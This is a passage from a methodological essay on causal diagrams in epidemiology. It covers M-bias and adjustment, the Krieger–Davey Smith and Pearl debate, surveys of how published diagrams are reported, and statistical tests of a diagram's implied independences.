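| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.140 | −0.078 |
| 0.7 | none | 0 | −0.316 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.236 | −0.458 |

In the last row, adjusting adds more bias than it removes, even though the mother's diabetes is a confounder. With the added arrows at 0.2, this starts to happen when the original four reach about 0.6. But arrows of 0.7 are very strong. In the four-arrow diagram, one would mean that childhood income alone accounts for about half of the variation in education.

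If the original arrows are 0.3, adjusting becomes the better choice once the two added arrows reach only about 0.04 each. One added arrow is enough on its own if it is above about 0.09. Someone who advises against adjusting therefore has to believe that the missing arrows are very close to zero, which is a strong assumption about pregnancy and child development.

The four-arrow diagram also omits any connection between childhood income and genetic risk, which has a similar effect. The two could be slightly correlated if diabetes lowered the earnings of earlier generations. With a correlation of 0.1 and no other changes, the bias is 0.009 without adjustment and −0.001 with it.

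*Adjustments and their Consequences* (Greenland and Pearl, 2010) gives graphical rules for working out whether adjusting for a third variable reduces a bias, increases it or leaves it unchanged. But researchers need a diagram to apply the rules, and they can't tell which diagram is right by comparing the estimates with and without adjustment. Suppose the estimate falls from 0.076 to −0.009 after adjusting. In the six-arrow model, education has no effect, and the adjustment removed confounding. But a four-arrow model with arrows of a little over 0.5 and a true effect of 0.076 produces the same three correlations. In that model, the first estimate was right, and the adjustment introduced bias.

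With data on childhood income, the researchers could check whether education and the mother's diabetes are unrelated among people with the same childhood income, as the four-arrow diagram implies. They could also adjust for both income and the mother's diabetes, which removes the bias under either diagram. In a set of teaching slides, *Introduction to Using Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Glymour similarly advises students to imagine several plausible ways the world might work and ask whether their planned analysis would succeed in each.

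### Adjusting for everything measured beforehand

Statisticians had already argued about M-bias for several years. In 2007, Donald Rubin recommended designing observational studies to resemble randomised trials as closely as possible. He said that researchers should make the treated and untreated groups similar on the characteristics recorded before treatment, and do so before looking at any outcomes. The usual tool is a propensity score, a person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment given those characteristics.

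Ian Shrier replied in 2008 that this could create bias if one of the characteristics was a collider in an M-shaped diagram. In 2009 Arvid Sjölander and Judea Pearl each sided with Shrier, pointing out that a variable isn't safe to adjust for just because it comes before the treatment. Rubin answered that it was unscientific to ignore a measured difference between the groups in the hope that unmeasured differences would cancel it out.

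Shrier, Sjölander and Pearl were right about the mathematics. The four-arrow diagram disproves any rule that adjusting for one more earlier characteristic can only help. But Rubin's position is a reasonable default when nobody is sure of the diagram, as the table suggests. In 2015, Peng Ding and Luke Miratrix examined this more generally and found that M-bias in linear models tends to be small compared with confounding, and that mild departures from a perfect M usually favour adjusting. They used the name "butterfly bias" for cases where the collider is also a confounder. They also reconsidered an example from the Rubin–Pearl dispute, in which smoking is the exposure, lung cancer the outcome and seat-belt use the collider.

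This default doesn't extend to every collider. Greenland compared the sizes of several biases in 2003 and found that adjusting for something that the exposure and outcome both affect can distort an estimate about as much as ordinary confounding can. Other kinds of collider bias tended to be much smaller. The linear model gives a similar ranking. With no true effect and every arrow at 0.3:

| Collider | Arrows the bias passes through | Bias after adjusting |
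|---|---|---|
| Exposure and outcome both cause it | 2 | −0.099 |
| Exposure and a hidden cause of the outcome both cause it (as with birth weight) | 3 | −0.030 |
| Two earlier causes, as in the M | 4 | −0.008 |

An ordinary confounder with two arrows of 0.3 gives a bias of 0.09, so the bias in the first row is as serious as confounding. A study that loses participants because of both their treatment and their illness belongs in that row, and following Rubin's advice about characteristics recorded before treatment wouldn't prevent this bias.

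A causal diagram doesn't show any of these sizes. In the slides, Glymour tells students that they have to assume some strengths for the arrows to know how much selection bias to expect, and that the bias is often small, but not always. It would therefore be unfair to treat the diabetes example, which illustrates a pattern, as a recommendation for a real study. The danger is that someone learns the pattern, finds a variable that fits it and stops looking for other arrows.

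### Whether diagrams narrow what epidemiologists study

In the 2016 essay that contains the pellagra and birth-weight arguments, Krieger and Davey Smith also complain more broadly that epidemiologists increasingly equate causal inference with a single approach. That approach combines causal diagrams with counterfactuals (comparisons with what would have happened under a different exposure). Krieger and Davey Smith think this limits both what counts as a cause and what counts as evidence.

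Their main example of a neglected cause is racism. They quote several methodologists who doubt that race can be a cause in this framework, because no imaginable intervention would change a person's race. Krieger and Davey Smith answer that researchers should ask about racism, which people have changed. Abolishing legal segregation in the American South in the mid-1960s reduced the gap between Black and white infant death rates by more than new health and anti-poverty programmes could explain. Krieger and Davey Smith add that racial categories and the relations between groups shape each other over time, which diagrams without loops don't easily show.

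Daniel and colleagues reply that the framework has no such restriction. An intervention has to be clear enough that people agree on what it means, but nobody has to be able to carry it out. For example, researchers can ask what would have happened if a woman hadn't inherited a mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Researchers have also estimated how many deaths in intensive care would not have occurred without hospital-acquired infections, although no known measure prevents all such infections.

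In discussing race, Daniel and colleagues separate the claim that something is a cause from the claim that its effect has a particular size. Suppose someone writes that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease if they had been Afro-Caribbean. The figure means little until the writer specifies whether these people would have had different genes, had different parents, or grown up in a different neighbourhood. An effect of racism is easier to define, because we can imagine changing how other people perceive someone's race. Daniel and colleagues therefore consider racism a suitable subject for the framework, and say that Krieger and Davey Smith agree with them without realising it.

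This reply addresses the claim that the framework rules out racism as a cause. *FACEing reality*, Krieger and Davey Smith's (2017) response to several commentaries, even cites a study Krieger worked on that used counterfactual methods to examine Black–white health differences.

A milder version of the complaint remains credible, partly because supporters of the framework accept it. As Krieger and Davey Smith report, Tyler VanderWeele agreed that some important questions, such as the health effects of social movements or war, don't suit these methods. James Robins, who co-wrote the 1999 paper, and Michael Weissman compared recent methods to a streetlamp that lights up some possible causes much better than others. A researcher who studies only the causes these methods reveal well will miss others, even if no rule forbids studying them.

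The 2016 essay has little evidence on how often this happens. Krieger and Davey Smith searched a database for articles indexed under causal inference and epidemiology, and found none from before 1990 and 558 by the end of 2015. These counts show how fast the phrase spread, but not which questions researchers stopped asking. To show that the field's questions narrowed, someone would have to compare the causes that epidemiologists studied before and after they took up the new methods.

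### Evidence that a diagram doesn't contain

As an alternative, Krieger and Davey Smith recommend "inference to the best explanation", a form of reasoning that the philosopher Peter Lipton described in detail. Researchers propose competing explanations and look for comparisons that only one of them can account for.

Lipton's example is the work of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s. Women in one division of a maternity hospital were dying of childbed fever much more often than women in the neighboring division. Crowding and diet were the same in both, so they couldn't explain the difference. A priest on his way to dying patients walked through only the division with more deaths, and Semmelweis wondered whether the sight of him frightened the women. But changing the priest's route made no difference, and changing the position in which women gave birth didn't either.

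Then a colleague cut his finger during an autopsy and died of a similar illness. The medical students in the first division often came straight from autopsies, while the midwives in the second division did none. When Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, deaths in the first division fell to the level of the second.

Semmelweis found the answer without a causal diagram, but he could test each idea by changing something in the hospital and counting deaths. Diagrams are most useful to researchers who can't do that. Daniel and colleagues also object more generally to this use of history, arguing that Krieger and Davey Smith picked out informal reasoning that succeeded and left out the many cases in which it misled people.

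They also reject the idea that their approach values only randomised trials. Their ideal study would assign exposures at random, but it would also have many participants, exclude nobody and follow everyone for a long time. A real trial may fall short on most of these, so an observational study can be the better choice. The two sides disagree less here than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both want researchers to combine studies whose weaknesses differ, which Krieger and Davey Smith call triangulation.

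Pearl (2018), in *Comments on “The Tale Wagged by the DAG”*, goes further and argues that triangulation needs causal diagrams and counterfactuals. He writes that even simple problems of combining results from different populations require them, so harder ones must too. He also complains that inference to the best explanation still lacks usable definitions of its key terms. The framework built on diagrams and counterfactuals is the only one he knows of that has made the idea precise enough to produce results.

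The complaint about definitions is fair. Two scientists can disagree about which explanation is best, and Lipton's criteria, such as scope and simplicity, won't always settle it. The argument about triangulation, though, is too broad. Researchers may need formal methods to calculate an effect in a new population from data on several others, but they didn't need them to see that sibling studies, cigarette-tax studies and randomised trials all pointed to smoking as a cause of low birth weight. A diagram can add a clear statement of what each study assumes. The comparison of mothers' and fathers' smoking, for instance, assumes that the same confounders affect both to a similar degree.

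The diabetes example is most relevant to another of Krieger and Davey Smith's objections, that a diagram offers no insight into which variables it omits. Pearl agrees but considers this a virtue. He writes that it would be a disaster if models produced information that the modeller hadn't put in. Every method can start from wrong assumptions, and he thinks a diagram makes them easier to find and fix.

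Davey Smith's own objection to the diabetes diagram supports Pearl on this point. He could state it as two specific arrows, and anyone who knows the rules can work out what those arrows change. If the researchers had written only that they "adjusted for relevant confounders", he would have had nothing so definite to criticise.

But Pearl also claims that the framework is as well protected from spurious causal conclusions as mathematics. That is true only of the step from the diagram to the adjustment set. In the diabetes example this step contains no mistake, and the advice is still bad if the mother's glucose matters. Krieger and Davey Smith had already quoted the biologist Lancelot Hogben's 1933 warning about baseless assumptions hidden behind "an impressive façade of flawless algebra". A published diagram doesn't hide its assumptions this way, but readers get the same firm advice from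 the four-arrow diagram whether arrows were left out because of decades of research or because nobody had thought about them.

Drawing every possible arrow isn't a practical remedy either. Krieger and Davey Smith reproduce a 2009 US military slide on strategy in Afghanistan with so many arrows that they compare it to spaghetti. Someone has to decide which arrows matter, and that requires evidence from outside the diagram.

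For the diabetes study, some of that evidence could come from the methods Krieger and Davey Smith list for smoking. A father's diabetes is also linked to the family's income and the child's genes, but his glucose doesn't reach the child in the womb. If a mother's diabetes predicted a child's schooling much better than a father's did, that would support the arrow from the mother's diabetes to education. Researchers could also compare siblings whose mother had diabetes during one pregnancy but not another. Both comparisons have weaknesses, because a mother's illness may disrupt a household more than a father's does, and a younger sibling grows up with an older, perhaps sicker mother. But they could give the researchers a reason to draw the arrow or leave it out.

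## What surveys of published diagrams found

Readers can object to a missing arrow, as Davey Smith did with the diabetes diagram, only if a study's authors show them the diagram. To find out how often authors do this, Tennant and colleagues searched four databases for health research from 1999 to 2017 that mentioned causal diagrams in the title, abstract or keywords, or that cited DAGitty, a free program for drawing the diagrams and working out adjustment sets. They found 234 articles, almost three-quarters of them published in 2015 or later.

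| What the authors made available | Articles (of 234) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diagram | 144 | 62% |
| The adjustment set implied by the diagram | 115 | 49% |
| An estimate using exactly that set | 101 | 43% |
| The estimand | 48 | 21% |

A few diagrams were missing by accident, for example because of a dead link, but in 84 articles the authors apparently never meant to publish one. They typically wrote only that they had used a diagram to choose confounders, and they specified in just 36 of the 84 that they had used it to find a sufficient adjustment set. Readers of these articles can't examine the diagrams' assumptions.

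Many authors also departed from their diagrams. In 159 of the 234 articles (68%), the main results included estimates from a different adjustment set, or from one whose origin was unclear. In 42, the authors used a statistical rule to help choose variables. The most common rule, used in 28 articles, keeps a variable if dropping it would change the estimate by more than a chosen amount. But adjusting for a collider can also change an estimate, as adjusting for the mother's diabetes did, so this rule can lead authors to adjust for a variable that they should leave out according to their diagram.

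These articles all come from researchers who chose to use diagrams, but most researchers don't use them. In *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025) reviewed 58 papers from 2020 and 2021, published in leading general medical journals and their sister titles, that tried to explain who gets a disease or does badly with it. Only three included a drawing of any causal structure. Diagrams are more common among specialists. *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data* covers 130 observational studies of causal questions, 64% of them from two leading epidemiology journals. Of the 130 studies, 31% presented a diagram.

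### What the diagrams contained

Tennant and colleagues examined the largest diagram in each of the 144 articles that had one. The median diagram had 46% of the arrows it could have had, and only four diagrams had all of them. Many of the missing arrows may stand for effects that don't exist, so leaving them out isn't a fault in itself. But the authors rarely explained their choices, and only eight articles cited evidence for any of the arrows drawn.

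Twenty-five of the diagrams had a super-node. About a third (53) included a variable that nobody had measured. The other 91 could be right, but it would be surprising if so many teams had data on every variable that mattered.

No team reported testing its diagram's implied independences against its data. At least 87 teams could have done so, even excluding the four complete diagrams, which imply no independences, and the 53 with unmeasured variables. Tennant and colleagues suspect that many researchers don't know such tests exist, or worry about redrawing a diagram until it fits one dataset too closely.

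The survey could easily have missed researchers who used a diagram without mentioning it in the abstract, and it probably over-represents DAGitty users. Tennant and colleagues chose not to judge whether any diagram was plausible, because a diagram records what its authors assume and the true causes are unknown. So the survey doesn't show how many of the diagrams are missing an arrow that would change the adjustment set, as the diabetes diagram may be.

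### Miscounted arrows

The survey also turned out to test whether people can read these diagrams. Eight of the researchers each took a random share of the articles and recorded details including the number of nodes and arrows in each article's largest diagram. Three members of the team then rechecked all the articles and, where the two counts differed, treated the first as an error.

The first count was wrong for 56 of the 144 diagrams, or 39%. The errors were only in the arrows for 48 diagrams, only in the nodes for two, and in both for six. The people counting study causal diagrams, and counting the arrows was part of their job, so a peer reviewer with an afternoon to spend on a paper is unlikely to do better.

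Larger diagrams produced more errors, as one would expect when there is more to count. After allowing for size, the layout and the software also seemed to matter:

| Diagrams | Share miscounted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows all run left to right or top to bottom | 30% | 12–47% |
| Arrows all run from corner to corner | 44% | 20–67% |
| No consistent direction | 41% | 31–51% |
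| Drawn in DAGitty | 32% | 23–42% |
| Not drawn in DAGitty | 50% | 36–64% |

Tennant and colleagues recommend making all the arrows run the same way, and they found such diagrams easier to read and criticise. The counts support this only weakly. Only 27 diagrams ran left to right or top to bottom, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Diagonal diagrams also had a consistent direction, but the researchers did no better with them. Nobody assigned the layouts at random, so authors who took trouble over the layout may have drawn clearer diagrams in other ways. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that they may have got used to DAGitty's style after seeing so many of its diagrams, which could explain the DAGitty result.

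Miscounting 29 arrows is also less serious than misunderstanding them. A reader could miss an arrow between two minor variables and still choose the right adjustment set. But missing an arrow from the mother's diabetes would matter a good deal, and a reader who can't count the arrows reliably can't be sure of having seen them all.

George Ellison, one of the survey's co-authors, returned to the miscounts a few years later. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, doubt that an ordinary printed diagram can hold more than a handful of variables and stay useful. They suggest that authors could instead publish a list of the arrows or a version in code, which software could read and count correctly.

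### Diagrams that don't match the analysis

The survey covered journals of every standing and stopped in 2017, so it doesn't show whether practice has since improved. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, looked only at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Their search found 165 studies, more than half of them in *The BMJ*. They kept the original studies that had published a diagram and used it to choose variables, which left 66 studies with 72 diagrams. These should be among the better examples, because Deng and Du had already excluded studies that didn't publish their diagrams.

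The authors didn't say whether they had any evidence for the arrows in 50 of the 72 diagrams (70% by the survey's rounding). They cited published evidence for 11 diagrams (15%), and for another 11 they wrote that evidence existed without citing it. The 15% is higher than the 6% in the older survey, but the two samples are too different to show a trend.

Deng and Du found a collider in only three of the 72 diagrams. They must be using the word narrowly, since almost any diagram with a confounder has two arrows into the outcome. They probably counted only variables that would cause bias if someone adjusted for them. If so, very few of these teams drew the kind of selection that can hide the harm of heavy drinking in a volunteer cohort, even though 60 of the diagrams came from cohort studies.

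The most striking result is that 39 of the 72 diagrams (54%) didn't match the adjustment that the researchers actually made. Deng and Du sort the mismatches like this:

| What the researchers did | Diagrams | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some of the diagram's confounders | 19 of 67 | 15 because of missing data, 4 for other reasons the authors explained |
| Adjusted for extra variables | 23 of 72 | 16 for variables that weren't confounders, 7 for variables not in the diagram |

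The figure is 67 because five diagrams identified no confounders. The two rows add up to 42, so at least three of the 39 diagrams had both problems.

The 15 cases of missing data are the least worrying, because a team that draws a confounder it couldn't measure is showing readers where bias may remain. If journals simply required diagrams and analyses to agree, some authors would probably erase such variables to remove the mismatch, and readers would be worse off.

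The extra variables are harder to judge. Adjusting for a variable that affects only the outcome usually does no harm and can make the estimate more precise, unlike adjusting for a mediator or a collider. Deng and Du count all of these as "nonconfounders", so the 16 cases could include both sensible choices and serious mistakes. For the seven diagrams that left out the extra variables, a reader can't tell whether adjusting for them was sensible or a mistake.

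Deng and Du didn't examine how much any mismatch changed a study's results. The 54% therefore measures how often the diagram fails to account for the analysis, not how often the results are wrong.

### Nineteen studies of surgery

A smaller review looked more closely at how researchers build their diagrams. Watson, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research*, found 19 studies of surgery and the care around it that included one. They scored each against a published protocol for building a diagram from earlier research. It has four stages:

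1. Draw a diagram for each relevant earlier study.
2. Check whether each arrow is plausibly causal.
3. Combine the results into one diagram.
4. Merge similar variables where there is a good reason to.

No team documented any part of stage 1. Fifteen completed at least half of the steps in stage 2, but only one reported the protocol's thought experiment of imagining how the outcome would differ if the supposed cause had been different. Fifteen also completed at least half of stage 3, and two completed stage 4. Watson and colleagues suspect that other teams merged variables without mentioning it, for example by combining several illnesses into a super-node called "co-morbidities".

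These scores are a little harsh. The protocol came out in 2019, after four of the 19 studies, and none of the 19 cited it. Teams also scored nothing for steps they took but didn't write down, so the zero for stage 1 doesn't mean that everyone ignored earlier research, and several teams did cite some.

The results for unmeasured variables don't depend on the protocol, and they are more troubling. Six teams never mentioned unmeasured variables. Seven acknowledged them in the text but left them out of the diagram, two drew them but didn't discuss them, and only three drew and discussed them. One of those three teams studied whether poorer people with head and neck cancer die sooner. It had no record of which patients carried human papillomavirus, which causes some of these cancers. The team put the virus in the diagram and used tumour location as a rough substitute.

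Seven teams left out variables they knew about. This is a reason to be careful with the mismatch figures, because a diagram that contains only the variables in the dataset is much easier to match.

The nineteenth team, which studied quality of life before and after heart bypass surgery, drew its diagram first and then collected data on every variable in it. Greenland and colleagues had this order in mind when they recommended diagrams for planning in 1999. Watson and colleagues warn, though, against leaving out a variable just because researchers don't expect to be able to measure it.

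### When authors drew their diagrams

Deng and Du found that researchers reported developing 26 of the 72 surveyed diagrams (36%) at the design stage. For the other 46, the researchers didn't say when they developed the diagram, so it's unclear how many of those were post hoc.

In their discussion, however, Deng and Du write that fewer than half of the diagrams "were developed at the study design stage". Their data don't establish this, because some or all of the 46 teams that didn't report when they drew their diagrams may have drawn them at that stage. If only 11 of them had, the total would be 37 of 72, a majority. If the other 26 teams' statements are accurate, the share of diagrams drawn at the design stage could be anything from 36% to 100%.

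A diagram drawn after data collection is not always post hoc. One of the perioperative studies used UK Biobank, whose data other people had collected years before. Researchers using existing data can still draw a diagram before the analysis, early enough to guide what they adjust for.

A mismatch between a diagram and the reported analysis is, if anything, slight evidence that the diagram was not drawn afterwards to justify the analysis, because someone doing that would have little reason to leave the discrepancy in. A perfect match is easy to produce afterwards. Suppose a team studying antihistamines and asthma had adjusted only for reactive airways, the popular wrong answer to the 1999 quiz. The team could draw the diagram without the arrow from pollution to reactivity. Reactivity would then no longer be a collider on any path that matters, adjusting for it alone would be sufficient, and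 the diagram would appear to justify the team's analysis.

The 42 articles in which authors used statistical rules come closer to direct evidence about the order of events. The change-in-estimate rule and *P*-values both depend on results from the data, so in those articles the diagram alone didn't determine which variables to adjust for. But the rules affected the choice of variables, and the authors may well have drawn the diagram before applying the rules and never changed it.

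Earlier drafts would be better evidence. Watson and colleagues think it plausible that some of the teams in their review drew several versions of a diagram before the published one, but none of the teams shared them. The most direct test would be to compare any diagram in a study's dated protocol with the one in the paper. None of the three reviews did this, so they don't establish how often diagrams are drawn post hoc, and the 64% should not be used as an estimate.

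### Whether diagrams have kept their promise

At the World Congress of Epidemiology in 2024, Peter Tennant, who led the survey of 234 articles, and the biostatistician Margarita Moreno-Betancur debated whether causal diagrams had fulfilled their promise. Tennant revisited the arguments in a seminar in March 2026. According to McGill University's *Have Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) Fulfilled Their Promise in Epidemiology* (2026), advocates say diagrams have made causal research more transparent and common mistakes easier to see. Critics doubt that diagrams have delivered these benefits, and point to a lasting gap between theory and practice.

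The surveys are strong evidence for the gap, but a published diagram with a few unexplained departures is still an improvement on choosing variables by statistical criteria alone. Researchers who don't draw a diagram still have to choose what to adjust for. Among the 58 papers that Reinhammar and Waernbaum reviewed, 13 used stepwise selection, in which variables enter or leave the analysis one at a time according to a statistical criterion. Eleven papers, including six of those 13, screened variables by testing each one separately for an association with the outcome. Neither method accounts for what causes what, and a reader who suspects that one of the variables is a collider has no stated assumption to dispute.

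None of these surveys measured whether diagrams lead to more accurate estimates. To find out, someone would have to compare studies that used diagrams with similar studies that didn't, on questions where a good randomised trial has since given the answer.

Ellison and Rhoma also fear that diagrams could do harm by becoming a form of "virtue signaling", included to make a study look careful. If reviewers and readers take the presence of a diagram as proof of good methods, they may examine the analysis less closely. The 84 articles that mentioned a diagram but never showed one would benefit most from this trust, though they deserve it least. Ellison and Rhoma offer no data on how much a diagram impresses reviewers, so this is a risk they foresee rather than one they have observed.

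A tidy diagram can hide a lot of uncertainty. Researchers redrew one from a published study of two treatments for blood clots and their effect on the kidneys. It was unclear when some of the variables had taken their values, and therefore which could have caused which. By the researchers' count, allowing for the possible timings of just two of those variables would take more than 240 versions of the diagram, some of which would call for a different set of variables to adjust for.

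## Testing a diagram against data

Researchers can sometimes rule out a version of a diagram by using data to test the independences that its missing arrows imply. If two variables are related in the data when the diagram implies that they aren't, something in the diagram is probably wrong. Free software runs these checks, but none of the teams in Tennant and colleagues' survey reported using them.

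### From a missing arrow to a test

Suppose a team believes that air pollution (X) makes children's airways more reactive (M), that reactive airways make asthma worse (Y), and that pollution affects asthma in no other way. Their diagram is X → M → Y. Adjusting for M closes the only path from pollution to asthma, so the two should be unrelated among children with equally reactive airways.

For a diagram of any size, the procedure is:

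1. List the pairs of variables that have no arrow between them.
2. For each pair, find a group of other variables that closes every path between the two. The direct causes of whichever variable comes later will always do this, if the team has measured them.
3. Use that group to predict each variable in the pair, and keep the errors in the predictions.
4. Check whether the two sets of errors are correlated. If the diagram is right, any correlation should be due to chance.

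The correlation in step 4 is called a partial correlation. With only one variable held fixed, it equals

(*r*(XY) − *r*(XM) × *r*(MY)) / √((1 − *r*(XM)²)(1 − *r*(MY)²))

where *r*(XY) is the ordinary correlation between X and Y, and so on. Let both arrows have a standardised strength of 0.5, on the same scale as the arrows in the diabetes model. Then *r*(XM) and *r*(MY) are 0.5, *r*(XY) is 0.25, and the partial correlation is zero, as the diagram implies.

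Suppose pollution also worsens asthma directly, with a strength of 0.2, and the team left that arrow out. *r*(MY) rises to 0.6 and *r*(XY) to 0.45, so the partial correlation is 0.15/0.69, or about 0.22. A study needs roughly 165 children for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the missing arrow has a strength of only 0.05, the study needs about 3,000 children.

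Textor, van der Zander and colleagues (2017) demonstrate the procedure in *Robust causal inference using directed acyclic graphs*, using an illustrative diagram from sports medicine about whether warm-up exercises prevent injuries. The diagram implies 64 independences. At the 5% level, about three would fail by chance even if the diagram were correct, so Textor and colleagues adjust the results for the number of tests. This adjustment makes real mistakes harder to find. With 64 tests, the team in the pollution example could need about 370 children instead of 165.

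Three implied independences still failed after the correction, all involving team motivation and warm-up exercises, which had no arrow between them. Textor and colleagues recommend adding an arrow from motivation to warming up unless there is a strong theoretical reason not to. The original diagram had four minimal adjustment sets (sets with no unnecessary variables) for the effect of warming up on injury, and the revised one has three. At least one of the original four would therefore have left some confounding in the estimate.

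This example is unusually simple because all the failures pointed to the same missing arrow. As Textor and colleagues explain, the data can also contradict an independence that the diagram implies because an arrow points the wrong way, two variables share an unmeasured cause, or there is measurement error. If the true relationships are curved, a test that assumes straight lines can also find a correlation between variables that are in fact independent.

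### How many failures are too many

Real diagrams often fail many of their tests. NASA maintains causal diagrams for 29 risks to astronauts' health. *Validating Causal Diagrams of Human Health Risks for Spaceflight* (Reynolds, Scott and colleagues, 2022) tested part of the bone fracture diagram using earlier studies of rodents. In this diagram, taking weight off the skeleton changes how fast bone forms and how fast the body breaks it down (resorption). These affect the bone's mass and fine structure, which determine its strength. Only one dataset could test all eight implied independences, and six of them failed.

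This result is weaker evidence against the diagram than it seems, because the tests used only 14 rats. Reynolds and colleagues counted a partial correlation as a failure if it was at least 0.15 in either direction. With 14 animals and two variables held fixed, chance alone produces a partial correlation that large about 64% of the time, so a correct diagram would fail about five of the eight tests. If they had required the confidence interval to exclude zero, the diagram would have failed only three tests, which is still more than chance would normally produce.

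Reynolds and colleagues kept the diagram and blamed the measure of resorption, which was involved in five of the six failures. It recorded how much bone the rats were losing on the day of the assay, not over the whole experiment. Their suspicion is reasonable, and in a second dataset with a cumulative measure, both implied independences they could test held. But they proposed it after seeing the failures, so it needs a separate test.

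They also conclude that the data "largely validate" the diagram, which is too generous. Most of the support comes from 38 tests of whether two variables were correlated at all, 32 of which succeeded. A diagram with every arrow drawn would predict those correlations too, so they are no evidence for leaving any arrow out.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure* (Naskinova, Kolev and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagram on more than 25,000 American adults, and 46 of the diagram's 51 implied independences failed. With that many people, a partial correlation of about 0.02 is enough for a failure, even after correcting for 51 tests.

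Some of the failures must be more serious than others. Two measures of blood sugar had a partial correlation of 0.80, which is unsurprising because they measure nearly the same thing. Waist size and blood pressure had a partial correlation of −0.041. Naskinova and colleagues take this as a sign of a missing pathway, although its magnitude is below the 0.05 they had set as the threshold for practical importance.

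Measurement error can make a correct diagram fail by about this much. In the pollution example, suppose a fifth of the variation in measured airway reactivity is error. Adjusting for the measurement then doesn't fully close the path, and the partial correlation between pollution and asthma is about 0.06, even with no direct arrow between them. A study of 2,000 children would reject the correct diagram about 80% of the time.

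Naskinova and colleagues called their diagram "a useful approximation" and still used it to choose what to adjust for. They may be right, but the tests don't support that claim. To support it, they would have had to argue separately that the larger failures don't affect the adjustment sets.

A diagram can also fit the data well. *Environmental Noise Exposure and Sleep Habits among Children* reports 165 tests of two versions of a diagram. Four tests were significant, all narrowly, compared with about eight expected by chance alone, and the researchers added no arrows.

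For the cases in between, *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing a diagram with scrambled copies of itself. The researcher keeps the arrows in place, shuffles the variable names at random and counts how many of the independences implied by the scrambled diagram fail in the data. After many shuffles, the researcher calculates what share of the scrambled diagrams had no more failures than the original. If that share is below 5%, the diagram fits the data significantly better than chance.

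They tried this on three diagrams that specialists broadly accept or that follow from how a system was built:

| Diagram | Variables | Arrows | Implied independences that failed | Scrambled copies that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling molecules in human immune cells | 11 | 19 | 8% | 3% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 50% | under 1% |
| Delays in a cloud computing service | 39 | 40 | 22% | under 1% |

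All three diagrams fit the data better than their scrambled copies, even though half of the independences implied by the car diagram failed. Simulated experts often failed this test, which Eulig and colleagues acknowledge may seem easy. On these three datasets, an expert who knew the arrows among 80% of the variables and guessed the rest did not, on average, do significantly better than chance.

Some diagrams are too simple for this method. The names in the chain X → M → Y can be ordered in six ways, two of which keep M in the middle and so imply the same independence. At least a third of the scrambled copies will therefore fit the data as well as the original, however much data the team collects. Eulig and colleagues recommend checking this share first, because a diagram is hard to refute when the share is large.

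Kook (2025), in *Falsifying causal models via nonparametric conditional independence testing*, reached a different verdict from the same immune-cell data. Five of the 55 implied independences he tested in a consensus diagram failed after correction. That is 9%, close to the 8% in the table, but he considers even one such failure enough to falsify a diagram. Kook asked whether the diagram is exactly right, whereas Eulig and colleagues asked whether it is better than a random one.

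Four of Kook's five failures involved the same pair of proteins. The fifth involved another pair, which also failed in a rival diagram and in data from five experiments that disturbed individual proteins. Repeated failures are much better evidence of a mistake than the overall percentage, and they show a researcher where to look for it.

### Diagrams that pass the same tests

A diagram can pass every test of the independences it implies and still be wrong. For example, if drinking causes low mood, which causes poor sleep, then drinking and sleep should be unrelated among people with the same mood. The same is true if poor sleep causes low mood, which causes drinking, or if low mood causes both drinking and poor sleep. Testing implied independences therefore can't distinguish the three diagrams, however much data we have on these three variables.

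But the diagrams call for different analyses, because mood is a mediator in the first and a confounder in the last. If mood were a collider instead, and nothing else connected drinking with sleep, researchers could detect this from the data, because drinking and sleep would be unrelated until the analysis adjusted for mood.

Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. Textor and colleagues examined a diagram with 41 arrows from a published study of whether bilirubin, a substance in the blood, affects high blood pressure. Forty diagrams, including the original, imply the same independences but differ in the direction of 11 arrows. The same minimal adjustment set works in all 40 for estimating the effect of bilirubin on blood pressure. Such a shared set exists for 51 of the 136 exposure–outcome pairs in the diagram, so for most questions the direction of the ambiguous arrows could matter.

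A team can also avoid failed tests by drawing more arrows, which leaves less to test. A diagram that passed every test may therefore have had very few. Readers need to know how many tests the team ran and how small an omitted effect those tests could have detected.

Unmeasured variables reduce the number of possible tests, since nobody can hold a variable fixed without data on it. Even with complete data, many tests may be impractical. *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* describes a diagram with 496 implied independences, of which 446 required holding at least 15 variables fixed. The researchers considered tests with that many fixed variables unreliable and used only the other 50. Many of the tests were also uninformative, because they concerned walking speed, step length and steps per minute, which are related by definition.

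### Repairing a diagram

When a diagram fails a test, the data may not determine which arrow to add. Suppose pollution and asthma remain correlated among children with equally reactive airways. Pollution might affect asthma directly, or an unmeasured factor, perhaps an allergy, might cause both reactive airways and asthma. In that case, reactivity would be a collider, and adjusting for it would make pollution correlate with the allergy and therefore with asthma.

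Neither change matters for estimating the total effect of pollution, which requires no adjustment in either version. The choice does matter for estimating the effect of reactive airways on asthma. If pollution affects asthma directly, the researcher can deal with the confounding by adjusting for pollution, but if the confounder is an unmeasured allergy, the researcher can't adjust for it.

Some teams repair their diagrams repeatedly. In *Risk assessment for canine periodontal disease using a hybrid causal Bayesian network*, researchers tested an expert diagram of gum disease in dogs against health records and a questionnaire. When a test suggested a missing arrow, they decided whether to add it, and in which direction, using their knowledge of the subject and a score for how well each version fitted the data.

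Repairing a diagram with subject knowledge is safer than following the tests alone, but it can still fit the diagram to noise. A team that ran 64 uncorrected tests on a perfect diagram could expect to add about three unnecessary arrows, after which the diagram would pass. Reynolds and colleagues warn that retesting a repaired diagram on the same data shows only how closely the repairs fit those data. They recommend treating the repaired version as a proposal and testing it on new data.

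### Alternatives that would change the answer

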